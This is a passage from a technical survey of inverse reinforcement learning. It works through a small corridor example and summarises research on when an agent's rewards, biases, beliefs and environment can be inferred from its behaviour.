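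Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should keep updating the reward and asking questions after deployment. Recent methods for correcting proxies do some of this during training. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a person compares trajectories from a policy trained on the proxy with trajectories from a trusted reference policy. The algorithm then changes the proxy only for transitions whose reward was wrongly high. The method keeps most of the designer's reward values, which IRD would discard, but it needs a reference policy and can correct only the mistakes that the comparisons reveal.

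*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that trains the agent against a set of plausible proxies that correlate with the true reward, without correcting the original proxy. Like worst-case planning with an IRD posterior, this protects the agent only if the set includes a reward close to what the designer wants.

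## Watching the agent in several environments

The agent's walk to C did not show whether it prefers A or B, but the observer can find out by building a wall between B and C. An agent with rewards (0.5, 0, 1) then settles in A, and one with rewards (0, 0.5, 1) settles in B.

If the agent stays in A and goes left in B, then V(A) = 10a and V(B) = b + 9a, and this policy is optimal exactly when a ≥ b. A reward function explains both observations only if it lies in both feasible sets, so the observer takes their intersection:

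b ≤ a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c

Every reward function in this smaller set ranks C at least as high as A, and A at least as high as B, so the order of all three cells is now a necessary preference.

A reward function picked from the first set alone can therefore predict badly. If the true rewards are (0.5, 0, 1), a robot given (−0.1, 0, 1) leaves A for B and earns 0.5 instead of 5. The simpler choice (0, 0, 1) predicts nothing, because when C is out of reach, every policy that starts in A or B is optimal under it.

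A third environment can show how strong the preferences are. It replaces the wall with a door that opens only 10% of the time when the agent tries to go right. An agent with rewards (0.5, 0, 1) stays in A because C is no longer worth the wait. If it starts in B, however, it keeps trying the door.

| Environment | What the agent does in A and B | Restriction on the rewards | Share of all rewards left |
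|---|---|---|---|
| open corridor | right, right | b ≤ c and a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c | 32% |
| wall between B and C | stay, left | b ≤ a | 15% |
| door that opens 10% of the time | stay, right | 0.53b + 0.47c ≤ a ≤ 0.47b + 0.53c | 1% |

The shares are for rewards drawn from a bell curve, as before, and each row includes the restrictions above it. On a scale where B is worth 0 and C is worth 1, the observer now knows that A is worth between 0.47 and 0.53. Each new environment adds linear inequalities, so the set of rewards that satisfy them all can only shrink or stay the same. These results assume that the agent's rewards stay the same when the environment changes, which would not be true of an agent that dislikes being near walls.

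### An experimenter who chooses the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh ask how much an observer could learn by designing the environments. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, and separate two kinds of ambiguity. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policies in any environment, so this ambiguity is harmless. Any other ambiguity, such as whether the agent prefers A or B, comes from the particular environment, and the observer can remove it with the right experiments.

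Their algorithm works as follows for d states:

1. Pair up the states, and in each pair let the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner. Where it settles has at least as high a reward. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates, so about log₂ d experiments find a best state.
2. Find a worst state in the same way.
3. Make the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability q and to the worst state otherwise.
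4. Lower q wherever the agent gambles and raise it wherever the agent stays, halving the range each time. The q at which the agent is indifferent is the reward of that state, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

The searches in step 4 run in all states at the same time, so the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough. The one exception is an agent with constant rewards, which may do anything, including behave like an agent that has preferences. The algorithm can therefore attribute preferences to it that it doesn't have.

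Few experimenters have this much control. Someone who studies a mouse in a maze can move the walls but can't make a step in one corner end in another. They can still compare how much the mouse values different places by using distance instead of the gamble. In one of the paper's mazes, the agent chooses a cell y that is 4 steps away over its favourite cell x, which is 11 steps away. If γ = 0.9 and all other cells are worth nothing, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ (about 48%) as much as x.

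For this restricted case, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that always picks the environment guaranteed to remove the largest volume from the current intersection. They prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to remove nearly the same volume. They also tested how well rewards can be inferred from a single environment, using Ng and Russell's selection rule in 100 random 10-by-10 mazes with ten values of λ. In each maze, one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. Even with the best combination of maze and λ, the inferred reward was off by more than 5 in the worst cell.

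In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a robot that acts for the same person in many tasks. Each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car, to the person's unknown general reward, which might cover courtesy to other drivers. The known reward fixes the units, so the general reward can be identified up to a constant. If the robot chooses the tasks, it can give the person a choice between staying in a state and leaving for a reference state, and adjust a bonus for staying until the person is indifferent. It can do this for all states at once, so the number of demonstrations depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of states.

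Usually the robot has to take the tasks as they come. It then keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still possible and acts on the rewards at the centre. Whenever its policy is more than ε worse than the best one, the person demonstrates the best one. The demonstration rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centre, and the robot encloses what is left in a smaller ellipsoid. With d unknown rewards between −1 and 1, the robot makes at most

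2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however unhelpful the sequence of tasks. With one corridor cell as the reference state, d = 2, and for ε = 0.1 (measured as average reward per step) the limit is 48 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). The robot may never learn the person's rewards under this scheme. If the same task keeps coming back, it learns nothing after the first demonstration, but it doesn't need to.

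### Two environments and a noisy agent

Rewards on state-action pairs are harder to identify, because potential shaping leaves one free number per state even when the agent is soft-optimal and the observer knows its noise level. A second environment gives a second formula for the same reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two environments. The observer knows every quantity except V₁ and V₂, so this is a linear system with one equation per state-action pair and two unknowns per state. Cao and colleagues prove that if the system leaves only the usual constant free, the two policies determine the reward up to that constant.

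They did not provide a convenient way to check the condition. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation and proved that it is necessary as well as sufficient. For each action a, write the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ contain the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. Then stack the results for all actions. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

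rank = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The rank counts the independent columns. There are 2|S| columns, and the constant always makes one of them redundant, so the condition asks for the highest rank possible. With three agents in three environments, the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

The corridor needs a rank of 5. The first environment in the table is the open corridor with γ = 0.9, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

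| Second environment | Rank | Reward identified up to a constant? |
|---|---|---|
| the same corridor with γ = 0.9 | 3 | no |
| wall between B and C | 4 | no |
| walls on both sides of B | 5 | yes |
| the same corridor with γ = 0.5 | 5 | yes |

The single wall that settled the order of A and B for state-only rewards isn't enough here. Every route into and out of A is the same in both environments, so the observer can't tell whether the agent likes being in A or likes arriving there. Walls on both sides of B solve the problem. The agent then can't move between cells, so its choices no longer affect its future and they show how the immediate rewards within each cell compare.

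Rolland and colleagues show that when two agents act in the same environment with different discount factors, the condition for identifying the reward depends only on how the actions differ in their effects. The same condition determines whether a single noisy agent reveals a state-only reward. The corridor therefore meets the condition if the agent can stay put, but not if it must move at every step.

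In some environments, the observer can't infer all of the agents' preferences, no matter how many agents they watch. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. A reward for rain adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so it doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Economists often face this problem, since market shocks and customer demand also change regardless of what the agent does.

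Even if the environments fail this condition, an observer may still be able to predict the agent's behaviour in a new one. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for this. An environment passes if watching another agent there would add no information about the reward, in which case any reward that fits the earlier agents also gives the right policy there. In a 400-state grid with random wind, the reward was never identifiable, but after watching four agents under different wind distributions, the observer could predict behaviour under any other distribution. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552 and identification required 799, but the firm's behaviour in a third, much more volatile environment was still predictable. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they recovered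 the weights exactly.

### Taking the reward to a new environment

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. With finite data, two environments can satisfy it and still be too similar to be useful. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for being in the second state. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on the next state. In the second environment, one action in one state shifts the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The rank is as high as it can be for any β above zero. Yet the opposite reward, −1 for being in the second state, explains the agent's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where the agent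 has real control, a policy that is optimal for the opposite reward loses about 4.8, when the total reward can't exceed 10.

They therefore measure how different two environments are. The shaping terms that leave behaviour unchanged form a flat subspace for each environment, and all such subspaces share the direction of the constant rewards. Let θ be the smallest angle between two of them once this shared direction is set aside. If both agents are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, then a policy that is optimal for that reward in any new environment loses at most

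ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where η and σ depend on the noise, the size of the rewards and the environment. A small angle makes the bound large. In a windy grid with one agent in a north wind and one in an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle, and the inferred reward then worked better in a south wind.

The bound is a weak guarantee. For the usual entropy bonus, it contains the factor exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward and τ is the weight on the bonus. With γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, this factor alone is nearly 500 million. The bound also gets weaker as the agent becomes less noisy, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for exactly optimal agents without further restrictions on the reward.

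Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to watch a soft-optimal agent. The learner first goes through each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one where the agent's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, after this warm-up, the worst loss in any available environment falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. An environment outside the available set may have a further loss that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it can depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

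They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. The table shows the worst loss (times 100) over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In the first column, the ten training environments differed from one another to a similar degree. In the second, some were near-duplicates and others unusual.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
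| active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| reward inferred from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| behaviour copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With a single training environment, copying the agent's behaviour worked better than inferring its reward and planning again. Russell's argument that rewards transfer better than policies therefore holds here only when the agent is observed in a variety of environments. Actively choosing the environments mattered most when some differed more than others, and it worked slightly better without the warm-up that the proof requires.

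In a second test with 100 random mazes, active choice without the warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A noisy agent with no goal in reach wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary cells are all worth the same.

Often the observer has demonstrations from only one environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using them to plan in another. One is to infer the reward first and then plan with it, so any error in fitting the first environment carries over into the plan. The other is to solve both problems together, which cancels most of that error. In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the state values from 83.4 to 6.7 when expert data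 were scarce. The resulting treatment policy hardly improved, with regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168.

Both methods rely on an assumption to remove the shaping ambiguity. In the simulator, the researchers fixed the reward for giving no treatment in every state. If such an assumption is false, the inferred reward can mislead a robot just as the shaped rewards did at the corridor's one-way door. For example, suppose the true rewards are (0.5, 0, 1) and the observer fixes the reward for staying at 0 in every cell. The reward that fits a soft-optimal agent is then 9 for going right in B. Once a wall blocks the way to C, a robot with this reward leaves A and pushes against the wall forever. More data from the open corridor would not correct the mistake.

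### Imperfect agents with a known error

Observing other agents in the same environment can also narrow the feasible set, even if they make mistakes, as long as the observer knows how much reward those mistakes can lose. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the example of a racing team that can watch its test drivers as well as its professionals. They assume one optimal agent and several others, each of which loses at most a known amount of reward, ξ, from any starting state.

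An optimal policy sets no upper limit on the penalties ζ for the actions it avoids, but observing an imperfect agent that takes those actions does. Poiani and colleagues prove that a reward is feasible when it has the usual form, V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a), and each imperfect agent's expected discounted sum of penalties is at most its ξ.

In the open corridor, suppose a second agent stays in A and otherwise copies the first, and the observer knows that it loses at most 1. It incurs the penalty for staying at every step, which after discounting adds up to 10 times the penalty, so the penalty is at most 0.1. With b = 0 and c = 1, this means a ≥ 0.79, and the first agent's walk already implied a ≤ 0.9. The bound on the loss rules out both (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1), since staying in A would lose 3.6 under the first and 8.55 under the second. The second agent is informative because it behaves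 differently from the first and still does nearly as well. If it had copied the first agent everywhere, or if the bound ξ were very large, the feasible set would have stayed the same.

Kim and colleagues do not require any demonstrator to be optimal. For each demonstrator, they find the set of rewards under which its loss is within its stated bound, then intersect these sets. A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the intersection if its bound is small enough and it spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator has tried.

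They prove two theorems about how close the intersection comes to the feasible set of an optimal agent. They measure the gap as the most the optimal policy could lose under any reward in the intersection. By the first theorem, the gap is small if the demonstrators' bounds are small and some mixture of the demonstrators visits each state-action pair about as often as the optimal policy does. The second theorem requires the demonstrators to vary enough that, under every seriously wrong reward, at least one of them would exceed its bound. It doesn't require any demonstrator, or any mixture of them, to be nearly optimal.

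A 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals illustrates the second theorem. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. The optimal policy under the reward the method chose lost 0.389 on average with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. Maximum entropy IRL's loss barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fits a reward to the pooled behaviour, which was mostly walking past portals.

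The researchers ran a similar test on a small language model, using five demonstrators that could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

These results depend on the bounds being true. If a demonstrator is worse than its stated bound, the intersection may exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown bounds as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. This can work when the aim is good performance, but it gives the observer no independent evidence of how rational the demonstrators are. Without such evidence, even watching them in unlimited environments may not reveal what they want.

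## When the agent's rationality or beliefs are unknown

An agent that walks to C and stays there may be maximising the rewards (0, 0, 1), or it may equally be minimising the rewards (0, 0, −1) by choosing the worst option at every step. Both explanations fit the whole policy, and a robot that acts on the second will avoid C. The observer can rule out the second explanation by assuming that the agent is optimal or nearly so, but nothing in the agent's behaviour supports that assumption over its opposite.

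### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) call the link between reward and behaviour a planner. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

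If any planner is allowed, every reward function R fits the agent's policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given.

A robot that has to act on the agent's behalf then cannot rule out a large loss. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy has a loss of at least half the maximum under some reward function. In the corridor, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss from A is 18, so every policy loses at least 9 under some reward function.

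A maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R act identically in every environment, including those with a wall or a sticking door. Observing the agent in more environments therefore doesn't help here, although it narrowed the feasible set when the agent was known to be optimal. From the same evidence, an observer who assumes that the agent maximises will conclude that C is better than A and A better than B, while one who assumes that it minimises will conclude the reverse.

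### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right pair

When too many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and they ask whether the simplest pairs are sensible. They find three that are not:

| Planner | Reward function | What this means in the corridor |
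|---|---|---|
| returns π for every reward | 0 everywhere | the agent wants nothing and just walks right |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for the rest | the agent likes each of its own actions |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for the rest | the agent dislikes each of its own actions |

The proof starts with the shortest program for any planner-reward pair that fits the policy π, including the true pair. Adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, gives a program for π. A few more lines give a program for any pair in the table. The shortest program for each pair in the table is therefore at most a few lines longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits. Adding environments doesn't change this, since the same program can compute the policy for all of them.

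Replacing (p, R) with the opposite planner and −R adds only two minus signs, so we can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish a person's reward function from its negative.

Both results depend on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair takes millions of characters, and Mindermann and Armstrong simply exclude such languages as unreasonable. We can also conclude little from the results about the corridor alone, where every candidate is short and a few extra lines are a large share of the total.

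They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a person's biases has to include details that the policy doesn't settle. For example, people will pay more or less for goods after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind. This argument is plausible but informal, and the problem with the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

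### What a modest assumption restores

People often work out what somebody else wants, even when that person is making a mistake, and they often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few weak ones will be enough to infer the rest from data.

The corridor gives some grounds for that hope. Suppose the observer assumes only that, from every cell, the agent does at least as well as it would by picking its actions at random. Working out the returns gives two inequalities:

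c ≥ 0.50a + 0.50b (starting in A) and c ≥ 0.35a + 0.65b (starting in C)

The condition for starting in B follows from these. The two tests rule out the minimiser, since (0, 0, −1) fails both. About 47% of all rewards fit, compared with 32% for an optimal agent. The observer can no longer conclude that C is the best cell, because an agent with rewards (1.5, 0, 1) also passes. The observer can still conclude that C isn't worse than both of the others.

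An assumption about the agent can help even if it is only roughly right. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated agents that were still learning their environment by trial and error. In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 possible reward functions, an observer who assumed that such an agent had a fixed noisy policy did barely better than the 4% expected from guessing, even after 181 runs. Assuming that an agent with a fixed policy was learning was also harmful. But an observer who correctly assumed that the agent was learning did well in most cases, even with the wrong settings for the learning algorithm.

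An agent's behavior while it learns can also reveal information about its rewards that a fixed policy doesn't. Giles and Chan built an environment with four reward functions that differed only by potential shaping, so a Boltzmann-rational agent would act the same under all of them. A learner that started with every estimate at zero acted differently under each, because its early experience depended on the rewards themselves. When the learner wasn't too noisy, the observer became certain of the true function. However, the observer knew exactly how the agent learned, and nobody knows this about a person.

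In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data too. Skalse and Abate say that Shah's group had significant practical difficulties.

### Which errors in the behavioural model are harmless

Any simple model of an agent will be somewhat wrong, so Skalse and Abate ask which errors still let the observer infer an acceptable reward function. They count a function as acceptable if it has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

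| Model the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| exactly optimal | none | none |
| Boltzmann-rational | any agent that tries every action but takes the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| soft-optimal | no simple description | a wrong weight on randomness |

The exact-optimality model is fragile because it assumes the agent takes every optimal action and no others. If the agent follows any other rule, this assumption is false for at least one reward function.

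The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates wrong assumptions about the agent better, but only for finding the optimal policy. Suppose the agent has rewards (0, 0.5, 1), takes the best action 90% of the time and divides the other 10% evenly among the alternatives. An observer who fits a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 and state-action rewards infers the right optimal policy. But the observer also calculates that, starting from A, staying there forever would lose 22 relative to the optimal policy, and moving to B and staying there would lose 26. The true losses are 8.55 and 4.05, so the observer picks the wrong second-best plan.

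A mistaken discount factor can cause worse errors, because shaping cancels out only at the discount factor used to compute it. Imagine two noisy agents with γ = 0.9, one with a reward of 1 in C and the other with the same reward plus shaping from a potential of 1,000 in B. They behave identically, so an observer attributes the same reward function to both. Suppose the observer thinks γ is 0.89. At that discount factor, the shaping amounts to a bonus of 10 for every step that ends in B. From C, moving to B and staying there would give the second agent a return of about 92, compared with about 9 for staying in C. The first agent's rewards still favour staying in C, so the observer must be wrong about at least one agent.

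Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen no matter how small the error in γ is. On their scale from 0 to 1, the inferred and true rewards can be about 0.5 apart, which makes them almost unrelated. Slight errors in the transition probabilities can be just as harmful when rewards may depend on the next state.

These are worst cases, and a smaller error in the discount factor produces them only if more of the reward consists of shaping. With state-only rewards in the corridor, the same error barely changes the inferred rewards. If a Boltzmann-rational agent has rewards (0, 0, 1) and γ = 0.9, an observer who assumes γ = 0.89 infers (0, 0.01, 1.02).

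Inference can also fail when the observed policy is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee a good answer in this case. The problem arises with agents that are almost indifferent between states. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational agent with rewards (0, 0, 0.001) goes right in B 33.36% of the time, and one with rewards (0, 0, −0.001) does so 33.31% of the time. A tiny error in these frequencies can reverse the inferred preference. An observer can avoid this by assuming that the rewards have some minimum size.

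Skalse and Abate summarise experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human biases led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors. So improving the model can be worthwhile even though the theorems offer no guarantee.

### Agents that change their plans

A fixed discount factor is a questionable assumption about people. Behavioural scientists often find that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), fits human choices better than γ^t. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the benefits one step later give 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode.

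With k = 1, the full plan looks good from home:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person is at the gym, exercising is a step closer and no longer looks worthwhile:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals. For any other kind, "optimal" needs a more precise definition, and Skalse and Abate give three. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it joins and exercises. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee its change of mind, so it joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees it and never joins.

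An observer who assumes exponential discounting will misread the naive agent. If going home is worth 0, the observer can explain a membership the agent doesn't use only by supposing that the agent likes buying memberships, or at least doesn't mind.

Knowing how a person discounts is still not enough if somebody wants to use the inferred reward with a different kind of discounting. If the gym rewards are changed to 14 for buying, −46 for exercising and −30 for going home from the gym, with the rest unchanged, the comparisons behind each choice come out the same, so resolute, naive and sophisticated agents all behave as before. But suppose an adviser plans for the person using ordinary discounting at γ = 0.9. Joining and exercising has a return of 8.9 under the original rewards but −3.1 under the new ones, in which case the person should go home at once. The adviser can't tell from the person's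 behaviour which advice is right.

Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, unless the two kinds of discounting give the next step the same weight. Their proof covers noisy versions of all three agents, which reveal more than exactly optimal ones. But it allows rewards to depend on actions and next states, as the gym example does.

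### Inferring preferences and biases together

An observer can infer an agent's bias along with its preferences by considering many possible agents, instead of assuming one bias in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a nearby donut may tempt an agent that discounts hyperbolically. The observer starts with uniform priors over the restaurants' rewards, the agent's beliefs about which places are open, its noise level and the strength of its discounting. The agent may be naive, sophisticated or time-consistent. A computer calculates the posterior by working through a grid of these possibilities.

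In one scenario, the agent takes the shortest route towards the café but stops on the way at the further of two donut branches. This is a poor choice whatever the agent likes, because the other branch was closer to the start. Under the model, the agent is either very noisy or naive. If it is naive, it values the café more than donuts, because it set out for the café, but not much more, because it gave in to temptation when it reached the donut branch.

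In another scenario, the agent reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut branch. A sophisticated agent would do this to escape temptation. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed and the agent may not know it, the model yields a second explanation, that the agent wanted noodles.

In the third scenario, the agent ends up with donuts on two outings and at the café on one. The model assigns a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise.

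Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the agent knew the area and showed them two earlier trips that suggested it preferred the café. These people rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the first two scenarios. Another 71 people explained the same routes in their own words without this background, and they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, in line with the model. For the three outings, 54% of 50 people thought the agent preferred the café, which is hard to distinguish from an even split given the 7-point margin of error.

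People's judgements are also a weak standard, since people may make the same mistake as the model. The model's success doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong, because its prior supplies the normative assumption. The prior includes only agents that pursue their own rewards, however clumsily, and excludes an agent that minimises them.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

Even a perfectly rational agent may go to C by mistake. Suppose it can't sense radiation, values protection from it at f per step, and otherwise doesn't care which cell it is in. If it thinks C is shielded with probability q, its expected reward per step in C is qf. Its behaviour depends only on this product, so an agent that is certain of a benefit worth 1 acts like one that sees a 10% chance of a benefit worth 10. If C has no shielding, an observer who assumes the agent's beliefs are accurate will conclude that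 it likes C for its own sake.

False beliefs about the layout can also reverse the inferred preference. An agent with rewards (0.5, 0, 1) that wrongly believes there is a wall between B and C stays in A, goes left in B and stays in C. An observer who knows that the corridor is open infers a ≥ c ≥ 0.1b + 0.9a, and wrongly concludes that A is at least as good as C.

An optimal agent rarely needs to randomise, yet real choices look random. According to Rawat and Rust, econometricians explain this by assuming that the agent sees part of the state that the observer doesn't. An apparent mistake may then be the best response to something the observer has missed.

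In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt assume that the agent is optimal and that the observer can see how much utility each decision brings. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it knows the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. Only its beliefs about other circumstances are unknown.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called X and Y. During training, 40% of patients had good blood pressure. X worked for all of these patients and Y for half of them. The AI will now treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. For the other 60%, the training data don't show what good blood pressure would change, so the AI may believe anything about them:

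- At worst for X, the AI expects X to fail for all of them and Y to work. X then has a success rate of 40% and Y has 80%.
- At best for X, the AI expects the opposite. X then has a success rate of 100% and Y has 20%.

The AI's preference for X over Y therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't predict its choice. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out Y if more than two thirds of the training patients had had good blood pressure.

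Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative beats it under every set of beliefs that fits the data. Watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities. But if the observer knows only that something about the patients will change, and not how, they can't rule out any decision from past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour whether an agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

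Weaker assumptions make the predictions vaguer. In the table, an observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's smallest possible advantage is above zero.

| Assumptions about the AI | Smallest advantage of X over Y | Smallest advantage of Y over X |
|---|---|---|
| accurate beliefs about training, known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| beliefs about training slightly off | −0.55 | −0.88 |
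| pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of observed successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| pursues a proxy with no known link to success | −1 | −1 |

The last row gives the least possible information, since utility in this example runs from 0 to 1. If the agent isn't quite optimal, the advantage also has to exceed the smallest difference the agent can reliably notice.

### Inferring the environment from the policy

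An observer who knows the agent's rewards but not the environment can also use the agent's actions to learn about the environment. For example, if an agent with rewards (0, 0, 1) goes right in A, the observer learns something about where "right" leads.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate exactly how much. The environment has n states and m actions in each, and the observer begins with a uniform prior over all possible transition probabilities. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal then provides

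n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. This is true of every non-constant state-only reward, whether the agent discounts, maximises its average reward or, with minor conditions, acts for a fixed number of steps. For three states and three actions, the answer is 4.75 bits.

The proof first takes any two policies and, in each state where they differ, swaps the effects of the two actions they choose. This turns every environment where the first policy is optimal into one where the second is, without changing volumes, so all mⁿ policies are optimal in equal shares of the possible environments. The proof then shows that ties between policies have probability zero. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to one of mⁿ equal regions, which provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

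That is also the most information a deterministic policy could carry, since there are only mⁿ such policies. The observer would need to know much more. With three states and three actions, the transition probabilities have 18 free parameters, and the policy's 4.75 bits reduce the volume of possibilities only by a factor of 27.

If every policy is equally likely under every non-constant reward, an observer who starts out this ignorant of the environment learns nothing about the reward from the policy. The walk to C is informative only because the observer already knows that going right in A leads to B. Harwood and colleagues extend their result to any prior that treats the action labels as interchangeable, but an observer who knows what "right" usually does doesn't have such a prior.

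An observer could learn more about the environment by seeing the optimal actions for many rewards. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) considers the extreme case, in which the observer knows the optimal actions for every reward of a given type.

Rewards that depend on the next state are the most informative, and they identify the transition probabilities in every state with at least two actions. If two environments differ in an action's transition probabilities, some reward for the next state has an expected value of 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Comparing that action with an alternative distinguishes the environments.

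With rewards on state-action pairs, the observer can work out how much better one action is than another under any policy, but can't determine all of the transition probabilities. If every transition probability is above zero, a family of environments with n states and m actions fits the observations, and n(n − 1) of the mn(n − 1) transition parameters remain free. For three states and three actions, that is 6 out of 18.

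State-only rewards reveal the least. Batra proves that two environments are indistinguishable in this case exactly when every policy has the same feasible set in both. In a two-state example, the table gives the chance of moving to, or staying in, state 1:

| Current state | Action | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 20% | 40% |
| 0 | b | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | a | 30% | 20% |
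| 1 | b | 50% | 50% |

In both environments, b is more likely than a to lead to state 1, so an agent that prefers state 1 always chooses b, and one that prefers state 0 always chooses a. The observer learns which state each action makes more likely, but not by how much.

Assuming that rewards depend only on the state therefore makes preferences easiest to infer in a known environment but makes an unknown environment hardest to infer. Batra also notes that ordinary data cover only a few tasks, and it is still an open question how much a limited set of rewards would reveal.

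## Estimating the set from data and testing trained agents

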